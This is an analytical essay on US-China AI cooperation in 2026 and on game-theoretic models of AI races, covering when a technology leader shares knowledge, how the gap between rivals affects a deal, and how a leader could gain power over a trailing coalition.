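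Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought this might be close to the most cooperation the relationship would allow. In remarks reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. In the model's terms, each side may overestimate its own chances. If the leader thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and the trailing state thinks it has 40%, their estimates add up to more than 100%, and there is less room for a bargain than either supposes.

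Washington and Beijing went somewhat further in November. Before a summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. On 20 November, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, saying "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two sides would negotiate them.

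Trump's remark suggests that he now sees more risk than he did in September, but his government still wants to stay ahead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Three days before he met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said after the meeting that the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition and that American labs needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

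Washington has so far accepted measures that make the race less dangerous without reducing its own chance of winning. An incident channel, for example, could prevent a war over a runaway AI agent without shrinking the US lead. Such measures may even weaken Washington's reasons to accept limits. In Aarne and Petrie's example, if the risk fell from 18% to 15%, the value of racing for a leader with an 80% chance of winning would rise from 0.98 to 1.02, and the leader would no longer want an equal agreement. But McGuire thinks the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, which might make a larger agreement easier.

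Beijing has asked for more cooperation than Washington has. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The model predicts this of a trailing state, which gains far more than the leader from equal terms. But it is weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own developers. A government that expects its rival to refuse can call for cooperation without expecting to have to accept limits itself, and Xi's reported words do not mention a limit on training in either country.

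In early December, the White House was still relying on voluntary measures at home. The companies that signed a safety accord with Trump in September have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee to oversee compliance is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report. The report adds that Trump does not share the fear that AI could destroy humanity and maintains that nobody can hold back its development. He should next meet Xi at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The United States would give up little by agreeing there to share test methods. Agreeing to limit training would be much stronger evidence that Trump now thinks the danger justifies giving up some of the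 American lead.

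## How the size of the gap changes the bargain

A leader's interest in a deal can change as its rival catches up or falls behind. In Aarne and Petrie's model, from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, each state chooses only once and the lead matters only by changing the leader's chance of winning, so the model does not cover this. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a race over many rounds, where each state can see and respond to the other's moves. In this draft, marked as preliminary, they conclude that a deal sometimes depends on the trailing state being neither too close nor too far behind.

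### The race and the deal

Two states do AI research over many periods. Each has a stock of knowledge, counted in discoveries that build on one another, and the gap is the difference between the two stocks. In every period:

- Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
- A state that does research has some chance of making a discovery. It also has some chance of causing a failure, such as an accident or a tool that terrorists can misuse, which harms both states.
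- Any discovery that goes beyond what both states know may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the whole strategic situation. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take.
- The state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share, if any.

A discovery yields value in every later period. A state that has it alone gets the full value, and if both states have it, each gets half. The first state to reach transformative AI also receives a prize in every later period, while the other state suffers a loss.

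If the two states ignore each other's past behaviour, they race. Stafford and Trager look for a deal that would stop the race without a higher authority to enforce it. In this deal, the leader continues its research and the trailing state stops. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps transformative AI for itself. If the leader ever fails to share, or the trailing state does any research, the deal ends for good.

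The deal guarantees that the leader reaches transformative AI first. The trailing state gives up the prize but gains knowledge without spending on research. Both suffer fewer failures, because only the leader tries out new technology and the trailing state receives only what the leader has already tested.

### When a large gap helps and when it hurts

The race may end once the trailing state is far enough behind, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. This can happen in two ways. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a trailing state with almost no hope of winning the prize stops doing research, and the leader need not offer it anything. If ordinary discoveries are worth more but failures do serious damage, the trailing state would keep doing research, so the leader shares knowledge to prevent the accidents that state would cause.

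The effect disappears when ordinary discoveries are valuable and failures do fairly little harm. The trailing state then does research however far behind it is, because catching up on everyday technology is worthwhile in itself. A leader would rather keep its discoveries, and will share them only if the trailing state is close enough to threaten its chance of winning the prize. The trailing state, however, will stop racing only if it is far enough behind to doubt that it can win. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because a deal needs a gap that is neither too small nor too large.

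The conditions for the Goldilocks effect come partly from proof and partly from computation. Discoveries must come quickly, but each must have only a small chance of being transformative AI. Ordinary discoveries must be worth a moderate amount, and the difference between winning and losing the race must be large. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, the states race whatever the size of the gap.

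### An example with numbers

In the paper's main example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery beyond the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period, and each period of research causes an expected 0.25 of harm to each state through failures. Winning the race is worth 1 per period, and losing it is worth -4. Each period of delay reduces a payoff's value by 5%.

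With these values, the trailing state refuses the deal at a gap of 1, both states accept at a gap of 2, and the leader refuses at 3 or more. Stafford and Trager show this in a graph. The table gives figures worked out from their rules, as multiples of the cost of one period's research. The leader's gain is for the case where it has just made a discovery and must decide whether to share an older one.

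| Gap | Trailing state's chance of winning a race | Trailing state's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.1 |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 12% | +7.8 | −1.2 |

Sharing a discovery halves its value to the leader, a loss of 0.45 in every later period, or 8.55 in total after discounting. Keeping the discovery avoids this loss but restarts the race. The risk of losing the race outweighs the benefit of keeping the discovery at a gap of 2, but not at a gap of 3.

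The leader's refusal is a problem of trust. By the same calculation, at every gap the leader would do better under a deal that both sides were certain to keep than in a race. But at a gap of 3 or more, it would rather break its promise once it had made a discovery. The trailing state can foresee this, so it doesn't stop its research. The shortfall at a gap of 3 is small, and a modest payment from the trailing state each time the leader shared would cover it. The paper does not consider payments in that direction.

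The leader's view of the danger matters as much as the gap. If the expected harm from a period of research were about 0.45 instead of 0.25, the leader in this example would share no matter how far behind the other state was. A government that worries little about accidents, as the Trump administration seems to, has a reason to share only when a rival is close behind.

### Why higher stakes can help

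Stafford and Trager repeat the example with a smaller penalty for losing the race, 1 per period instead of 4. The trailing state now accepts the deal at any gap, because coming second is less bad. But the leader also has less to fear from losing, so it refuses to share even at a gap of 1.

Higher stakes make both states more eager to win, but a trailing state that is far enough behind still prefers the deal because it has so little chance of winning. The leader becomes willing to share with more distant rivals, since even a small chance of defeat is now a serious risk. If the stakes are high enough, there are some gaps at which both states would accept the deal.

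In Aarne and Petrie's model, by contrast, a bigger prize makes the leader less likely to join. The models differ because the leader gives up its chance of dominance under an equal agreement but keeps the prize under Stafford and Trager's deal. A leader that cares a lot about winning may therefore reject a joint project with equal votes but accept a deal in which it shares older technology and stays ahead.

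### Why sharing can work when paying does not

The leader could instead pay the trailing state to stop its research. A single payment fails because the trailing state can take the money and then resume the race. Regular payments fail because the trailing state is no longer learning anything, so each of the leader's discoveries widens the gap and weakens the threat to resume the race, until the leader can stop paying without risk. The trailing state expects this and would restart the race shortly before the payments end. The leader expects that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. Repeating this reasoning leads both states to conclude that the deal is not worth starting.

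Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the trailing state can always return to the race with the same chance as before, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works and payments do not when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. Under other conditions, only payments work, and if discoveries are rare enough, the payments can last long enough to satisfy the trailing state.

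The leader could also let the trailing state use its technology without revealing how it works, as AI companies do when they sell access to their models. Stafford and Trager mention this option but do not model it. By their reasoning, it should work more like a payment than like shared knowledge, because merely using the leader's models does not make a state better at building its own.

The deal does not always require inspections. In one extension of the model, the trailing state can do research in secret. For some parameter values it would cheat, so the leader never agrees to share. For others it has no reason to cheat, because the small chance of winning is not worth the cost of the research and the failures it might cause. In another extension, the trailing state cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader promises to share one on a fixed schedule. This can also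 work, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share, and the deal then collapses even though nobody cheated.

The paper's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which shares civilian nuclear knowledge and checks that states without nuclear weapons are not building them. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty as only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other states objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade, and the two powers added guarantees of access to civilian technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, because these states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but not so close that they insisted on building one. The comparison is imperfect because the bomb already existed, so nobody was still racing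 to be first. Some of the research Stafford and Trager cite also finds that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, which suggests that shared knowledge can make cheating easier.

### What a trailing coalition might gain by moving closer

Suppose several trailing states are racing the leader separately, and the best of them is three discoveries behind. With the values in the example, the leader will not share. If the states pool their work and their joint project is only two discoveries behind, the leader's best choice is to make a deal, because the coalition is now enough of a threat to be worth bargaining with.

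This is an inference from the model, since Stafford and Trager do not discuss coalitions. If it holds, it supports the order in Forethought's plan, where a group of democracies organises before negotiating with the United States. But pooling could also rule out a deal that had been possible. If it narrowed the gap from 2 to 1, the coalition itself would rather race.

Nobody can say whether China's seven-month lag, or Europe's longer one, corresponds to a gap of one, three or ten discoveries in the model. The model can therefore show that such limits may exist, but not which side of them a real coalition would be on.

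The two states also make discoveries equally often when they do research, and the trailing state catches up only through luck. Under the same rules, if it made discoveries half as often as the leader, its chance of winning from a gap of 2 would fall from 24% to about 1%. The leader would then have very little to fear. A coalition would therefore have to make discoveries about as often as the leader to bring it to a bargain. A single jump forward from combining what its members already know would not be enough. Whether pooling could achieve either is a separate question.

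Unlike a single state, a coalition has members who must jointly agree to stop racing, and the leader could offer one of them a better deal to leave. The model also leaves out sabotage and conflict, but a leader might respond to a growing threat by restricting chips instead of sharing knowledge.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models many players, any two of whom can make a deal. It finds that direct deals are not currently worthwhile, because the partners must find each other, agree on how to share intellectual property and set up ways to check compliance. It also finds that cooperation speeds up AI development and so increases the total expected damage, unless the partners pay a fee that reflects the added danger. The analysis is mainly about AI companies, but governments that pool their research would face the same difficulties and could also increase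 the danger.

The trailing state in Stafford and Trager's deal gives up transformative AI. Coalition members might get a steady supply of older technology, but they would have no vote over the most powerful system and no protection from its owner once it existed. The model sets this loss at a fixed 4 per period. States that feared complete domination would put it much higher and might refuse the deal at gaps where the model predicts they would accept.

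### Whether other models agree

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result about the leader in a different way in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. The further the leading firm gets beyond what safety research can handle, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The leader can keep racing, or it can slow down until its rival catches up, after which both advance at the pace of safety research.

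The main analysis covers outcomes in which the firms respond only to current positions. Among these, racing is the only stable one when the danger is low. When the danger is high, constant racing is no longer stable but pacing is. In between, both are stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do, much as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In one example from this middle range, a leader that waits for a rival and then has to race anyway earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. It still prefers to race, because waiting would trade its lead for a short period of safety. Waiting would be better if the rival were going to slow down after catching up.

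Fudenberg and Koh also find that a follower has reason to hurry, since slowing down makes the leader less willing to wait. This supports the idea that trailing states can get a leader to cooperate by narrowing its lead. The model describes companies that maximise profit, though they think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

They add that hidden progress makes restraint harder. If firms keep new models private, a cheater can build a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, restraint may survive only if the delay before release is short. American companies already delay releases this way, so other states could find it hard to trust a promise to slow down.

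Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find the opposite effect of the gap. Their preprint models two states that each choose once whether to race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control of it. As the gap widens, the leader becomes more willing to pause and the trailing state less willing.

Suppose the winner gets everything and there is moderate uncertainty about who will win. If the two states are level, the formulas imply that each will join a mutual pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 0.76 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the leader has a 75% chance of winning, it will join however small it thinks the harm from losing control would be, but the trailing state will join only if it thinks that harm would be at least 1.64 times the benefit of a safe victory.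 At some levels of harm, the leader would even pause alone while the trailing state raced to overtake it.

The results differ because the leader gives up different things under the two agreements. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader must share knowledge, which seems less worthwhile the safer its lead is. Roussel and colleagues assume that a mutual pause leaves each state's chance of eventually winning unchanged, so a leader with a 75% chance gives up very little by pausing. Their result therefore applies to limits that preserve the lead, not to MIRI's draft agreement, under which the United States would give up its lead. A trailing coalition that wants shared technology thus has reason to narrow the gap, while one that wants a pause might make the leader more reluctant by doing so.

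### The danger of a closer race without a deal

Narrowing the gap could also make the race more dangerous if no deal follows. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its safety, builds AI first. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of safety. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how bad a rival's success is for a team. At 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

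If everyone knows how skilled the teams are, the leading team's safety equals the gap in skill divided by enmity, up to 1. The leader is as cautious as it can be without the second-place team gaining by cutting its own safety to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.6, the risk of disaster is 40%. If the gap narrows to 0.3, the risk rises to 70%. If enmity also halves, the risk returns to 40%.

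In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it is unclear whether a trailing coalition would raise or lower the danger. They recommend merging teams, since fewer competitors usually means less danger. But a merger of the trailing teams could also narrow the gap with the leader, which adds to the danger unless relations with it are good. The model does not include bargaining, so a closer race cannot lead to a deal in it.

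Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck and still finds that states cut safety sharply when they learn they are close, and compete less when they learn they are far apart. On balance, revealing each side's capabilities makes the race safer than if each side knows only its own, except when a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

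Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a close race can be safer than a lopsided one. A trailing state that is hostile to the leader and fairly capable will use risky technology to try to win while it is behind, so the danger to both states falls if it catches up. If the trailing state is weak or only moderately hostile, it will use risky technology only after catching up, so a closer race is more dangerous. They think the United Kingdom would be unlikely to take such risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might.

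A coalition of American allies would probably be in the less hostile group. It would add little danger while it was well behind, and more as it caught up. It would do best to seek a deal while still behind, which is also when, in Stafford and Trager's model, it has the most reason to accept one.

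## How a leader outside the coalition could gain power over it

The harm to a state that came second in an AI race would depend on how much power the winner gained over it, and could range from higher prices to the end of its independence.

### Domination and lesser forms of power

A state has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other strengths is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this definition in 2014, and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies it to countries. Whether a lead is large enough depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let one state dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than threatening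 destruction, because a dominant state may also have to be safe from attack, now and in future. North Korea, for example, can threaten great destruction without being able to dominate anyone.

A leader could have much less power than this and still worry a coalition. If its companies sell most of the world's AI, it has market dominance and can charge high prices, but customers who dislike the terms can buy a worse model elsewhere. Dependence is more serious, because once another state's banks, hospitals and ministries rely on the leader's models and have no adequate substitute, the leader can demand political favours by threatening to cut off access.

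A leader may also have enough military superiority to win most wars but still be deterred from attacking some opponents by the damage they could do. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gives the example of Russia. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and US conventional forces are far stronger. But Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it cares about enough, which limits what the US can demand.

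### Military and cyber superiority

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to domination by force. A state with a secure second strike can suffer a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating effect. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways an enemy could remove this ability. It could destroy every weapon at once, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build defences good enough to stop the missiles that survive an attack.

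Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that all this is physically possible and that only cost has prevented it. The argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, testing and paperwork for military hardware. If that cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the state with better AI could stop each new missile for a tenth of its cost. It could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as well as radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines.

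The fall in cost may be smaller than Pimpale expects. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, which spend 28% to 48% of their budgets on research and development and another 21% or 22% on administration. If AI did all of this work for free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of about two at one company and three at the other. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale expects some savings there, because testing and development account for much of the price of many components, but the companies would still have to pay for materials, welding and launches.

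Submarines are also very hard to find. Winter-Levy notes that an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, that seawater blocks radar, and that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. The attacker would need to find every submarine at once, since a single one can carry up to 200 warheads. The other side would also use decoys and jamming. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

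That forecast depends on rivals having time to respond, and Lalwani acknowledges that it might not hold if AI takeoff is very fast. Even then, a president would have to trust that an AI system had located every enemy weapon.

Nuclear deterrence is a good reason to doubt that a leader could soon dominate China or Russia, but it offers less protection to a coalition of American allies. Of the eight states that would join the United States in Forethought's joint project, only the United Kingdom has nuclear weapons, and most of the others rely on the American arsenal for protection. Nuclear threats are also credible only over a state's most basic interests, such as its territory or the survival of its government, so they would not stop a leader from withholding chips.

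Cyber superiority could come sooner. A leader whose AI finds software flaws before anyone else's can read rivals' communications, copy their research and disable their networks, while fixing the same flaws in its own systems. The gap between the best American models and Kimi K3 in the Chrome test suggests that a lead of a few months could matter a lot here. But a flaw becomes useless once the software's owner fixes it, and trailing states can use the leader's models to find flaws in their own software if they can buy access. Pimpale thinks hackers are unlikely to take over a nuclear early-warning system outright, though AI could help them confuse or delay it.

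### Growth that outruns everyone else

A leader could also become dominant without attacking anyone, if its economy outgrew all the others. This does not happen under steady exponential growth, because output rises by the same percentage every year. If two countries follow the same path a year apart, the ratio of their outputs stays constant. At 3% annual growth, the leader always produces 1.03 times as much as the follower.

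Now suppose the leader's output at time *t* is 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is a fixed date. Growth speeds up as *T* approaches. A follower one year behind on the same path produces 1/(*T* + 1 − *t*).

| Time left before *T* | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 months | 4.0 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 1 month | 12 | 0.92 | 13 |

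The follower is one year behind throughout, but the leader goes from producing 20% more to producing 13 times as much.

Such growth must stop at some point, since no economy can produce an infinite amount. If it stops five years before *T*, the leader never gets more than 20% ahead. If it stops three months before *T*, the leader's economy is briefly five times as large as the follower's, but the follower reaches the same limit a year later. The leader would have to use that year to make its advantage permanent. Forethought suggests that it might claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, but is unsure whether a country could claim a larger share of those resources than its share of world output.

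Forethought expects growth of this kind because AGI and robots would let an economy turn output into more labour. That labour would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour, so the economy would grow faster as it got larger. The article acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Countries also trade, so what matters is the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country had the same AI and the others traded freely with each other, they would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought estimates that if the United States' share rose as Britain's did in the industrial revolution, it would reach about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so the allies could help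 the United States outgrow China. If the United States left them out, they could join a bloc large enough to outgrow it, provided they had comparable AI.

### Why the leader would have to try hard

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Otherwise other countries would copy the leader's discoveries. They can train their own models on the outputs of any AI that its developer sells, a method called distillation, and take robots and chips apart to see how they work. Tobias Sytsma notes in a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded in this way, although Britain tried to prevent it.

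Copying might be too slow to matter if only the leader had AI capable of doing research. Human engineers could take months to understand a new product, and the leader might have replaced it by then. But if trailing states had AI nearly as good, they could copy faster. A coalition could therefore benefit from having its own capable model, even if the leader's was better.

Users outside the leading country would also receive some of the gains. American AI companies would need foreign workers, factories and raw materials to get the most from their models. Forethought imagines a superintelligent American system telling workers in Germany how to build better robots in German factories. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit, and the robots would be in Germany. If there were only one AI company, it could charge monopoly prices and keep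 most of the profit. The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would then lose revenue and perhaps lose customers to Chinese rivals.

This is why the leader's determination matters. Many Americans would object to making their own country poorer to exclude other democracies. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might make the effort, as might a bloc of the United States and its allies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states. Export controls on chips are already a step in that direction. On this reasoning, China has more to fear than Europe or Japan, although a US government that saw its allies mainly as competitors might treat them the same way.

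Physical bottlenecks would slow the leader down. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. Forethought estimates that the stock of machines and buildings could double about once a year soon after AGI. It considers a company that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. At that pace, the company would need almost nine doublings, or nearly nine years, to overtake everyone else. If AI had already made itself far more capable, each doubling might take only a month, and trailing states would have less than a year before the company overtook them.

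Trailing states could also refuse to trade with the leader. If they did, the United States, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch equipment maker ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Forethought replies that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The leader could also avoid the shock by reducing its dependence on trade gradually. But a break need not hurt every country equally. An embargo by the states that supply chipmaking equipment could hurt the leader's AI industry more than their own economies. It would work best before the leader had replaced its suppliers.

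### When an early lead lasts

Sytsma models when an early lead in AGI grows and when it fades. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which the leader's advantages reinforce one another until the follower cannot restore the balance on its own. The report leaves open whether such a lead in income would become political or military power.

The model has two blocs and assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour. It tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI (*x*), in how widely it uses AI (*z*) and in hardware (*h*), all as logarithms of ratios. The leader starts with a boost that lasts between three months and two years. After the boost has faded, and while hardware is plentiful, the gaps change at these rates:

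- Quality: *ax* + *βz*
- Use: *ρx* + *bz*
- Hardware: *μy* + *ch*, where *y* is the gap in income

If *a*, *b* and *c* are negative, each gap tends to shrink as the follower copies and invests. The other terms work against this. *β* is how much the leader learns from using AI, *ρ* is how much the use of AI grows as AI improves, and *μ* is how much hardware grows with income. When hardware runs short, the leader can learn only from the AI it has the chips to run, so *h* replaces *z* in the first line.

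If *a* is positive, better AI speeds up AI research, which widens the gap in quality further, as in an intelligence explosion. If *a* is negative, the lead can still grow through learning from use, as long as *βρ* is greater than *ab*. For example, if the gaps in quality and use would each shrink at 20% a year with nothing to sustain them, *ab* is 0.04, and the lead grows if *β* and *ρ* are both above 0.2.

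The lead can also grow if hardware is scarce and the leader spends enough of its extra income on more hardware. When capital adjusts quickly, this requires *βμ* to exceed *a*(*c* + *μ*). The following examples use the same 20% rate for quality and hardware. If *μ* is 0.1, which Sytsma compares to wartime levels of spending, the lead grows once *β* is above 0.2. If *μ* is 0.003, near the level of global cloud spending in 2025, the lead fades for every value of *β* in the report's range.

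Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. Between 20% and 24% of runs moved back towards equality, depending on how long the head start was and how quickly investment responded. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year.

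| Leader's head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs the lead was growing slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher. A longer head start affected how large the lead became but hardly affected whether it grew.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for *a*. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs assumed that AI progress feeds on itself. Those runs made up 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. By these figures, roughly 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing progress reached that gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI will greatly speed up AI research, which is an input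 to the model.

The trailing bloc would have some time to respond. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the summary, reports a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 14.5 years without self-reinforcing progress and about 10 years with it, though some runs with it took only three. Sytsma also tested a package of measures that would slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, starting when the leader was five times as rich. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the relevant runs without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12% of those with it. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%.

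This is a reason for a trailing coalition to use its chokepoints early or not rely on them at all. However, the test assumes that the follower can impose the restrictions. The model also leaves out alliances and the possibility of losing control of the AI, and it does not explicitly include trade between the blocs.

### Control over access

A leader can have power over a coalition without outgrowing it if the members need its models or chips. When a company runs a model on its own servers, its government can order it to cut off foreign users almost at once, as Washington did with Mythos in June 2026. The harm depends on how good the best replacement is. An open-weight model seven months behind might handle only tasks less than a third as long as those the leader's model can handle. That is a serious loss, but far smaller than losing AI altogether. The loss would be larger if developers stopped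 publishing the weights of their new models.

A cut in chip supply takes effect more slowly, because the chips a country already has keep running. But the country cannot expand its data centres or easily replace worn-out chips, so it falls further behind as others add more. For a coalition that trains its own models, this is a greater threat than losing access to the leader's models, because it may be unable to train its next model.

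The leader could also restrict access less openly. Its companies could keep the best model for domestic use and sell an older one abroad. Forethought suggests that American companies might instruct their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy new technology. Customers might struggle to tell such a refusal from a lack of ability.

Each time the leader uses this power, its companies lose sales and its customers have more reason to find another supplier. Trailing states can also retaliate by withholding equipment and materials. As long as China offers usable models and ASML remains hard to replace, control over access gives the United States a strong bargaining position but nothing close to domination. If only one country had AGI and the rest of the world depended on it, a threat to cut off access could be enough to dictate other countries' policies.

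### Why promises of restraint may not hold

A leader could promise not to use its power against the coalition, but a bargain can fail because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once its power has grown. This is known as the commitment problem.

Suppose a leader has promised not to exploit the coalition, for instance through monopoly prices, but could gain 30 by doing so. Today the coalition could respond by withholding chipmaking equipment, and the leader would lose 50, so it keeps its promise. Three years later the leader makes most of the equipment itself and would lose only 10 from the same response. If it cares only about these gains and losses, it will now break the promise, even if it made the promise sincerely. The coalition can foresee this and may refuse a deal that would benefit both sides if both kept it. The leader that Stafford and Trager describe has the same difficulty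 when it is three discoveries ahead.

The commitment problem also makes concessions to the leader risky. If the coalition guarantees the leader a supply of equipment in return for restraint, the equipment helps the leader grow and may end its need for the coalition sooner. A concession the leader has already received gives it no reason to show restraint later, unless the coalition can take the concession back. Making concessions in stages is safer, but it works only while the leader still wants the next one.

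In turn, a leader that shared its best technology now in return for ten years of payments would worry that the coalition might stop paying once it had caught up. Each side would therefore like the other to deliver first.

Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign a treaty to protect nuclear deterrence, because it has no reason to join one that benefits only the trailing state. But a leader that fears a war or a loss of control over AI would benefit too, so it would have a reason to sign. It might still change its mind later if the danger seemed to pass.

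A government may also keep its promises because it values its reputation or its allies, or because it believes that dominating other democracies is wrong. But an election can replace the people who have these motives. Forethought mentions that states might one day use AI to make commitments they cannot break, but doesn't explain how this would work.

A leader could also come to dominate trailing states that join it in a joint project. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to exclude anyone. Forethought thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc of countries together. A member that supplied something the others could not replace would have less need to rely on a shared ideology.

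## What terms could bring a leader in

The terms most likely to attract a leader are those that leave it in control, but they also give the other members the least protection from it. Forethought has detailed one set of terms for a joint project it calls "Intelsat for AGI", after a satellite consortium that the United States once led. The January 2026 proposal is unfinished, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but few plans describe so fully what the United States would have to accept.

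### Shares and votes

Countries would hold shares in the project and vote in proportion to them. The United States would have 52%. The other eight founders (four close intelligence partners and four countries that matter to the chip industry) would share 15%. All countries that kept to the rules would share another 10%, half of it split equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

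China could buy shares but would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes that Washington would refuse. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but it would not be a founder either, because including it would make China less likely to join.

The project would hire one or more AI companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need its permission to train any other model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Countries that stayed outside but respected the same limit would get access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would refuse all AI-related trade with countries that neither joined nor respected the limit.

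Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including what principles to train into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four could block a major decision.

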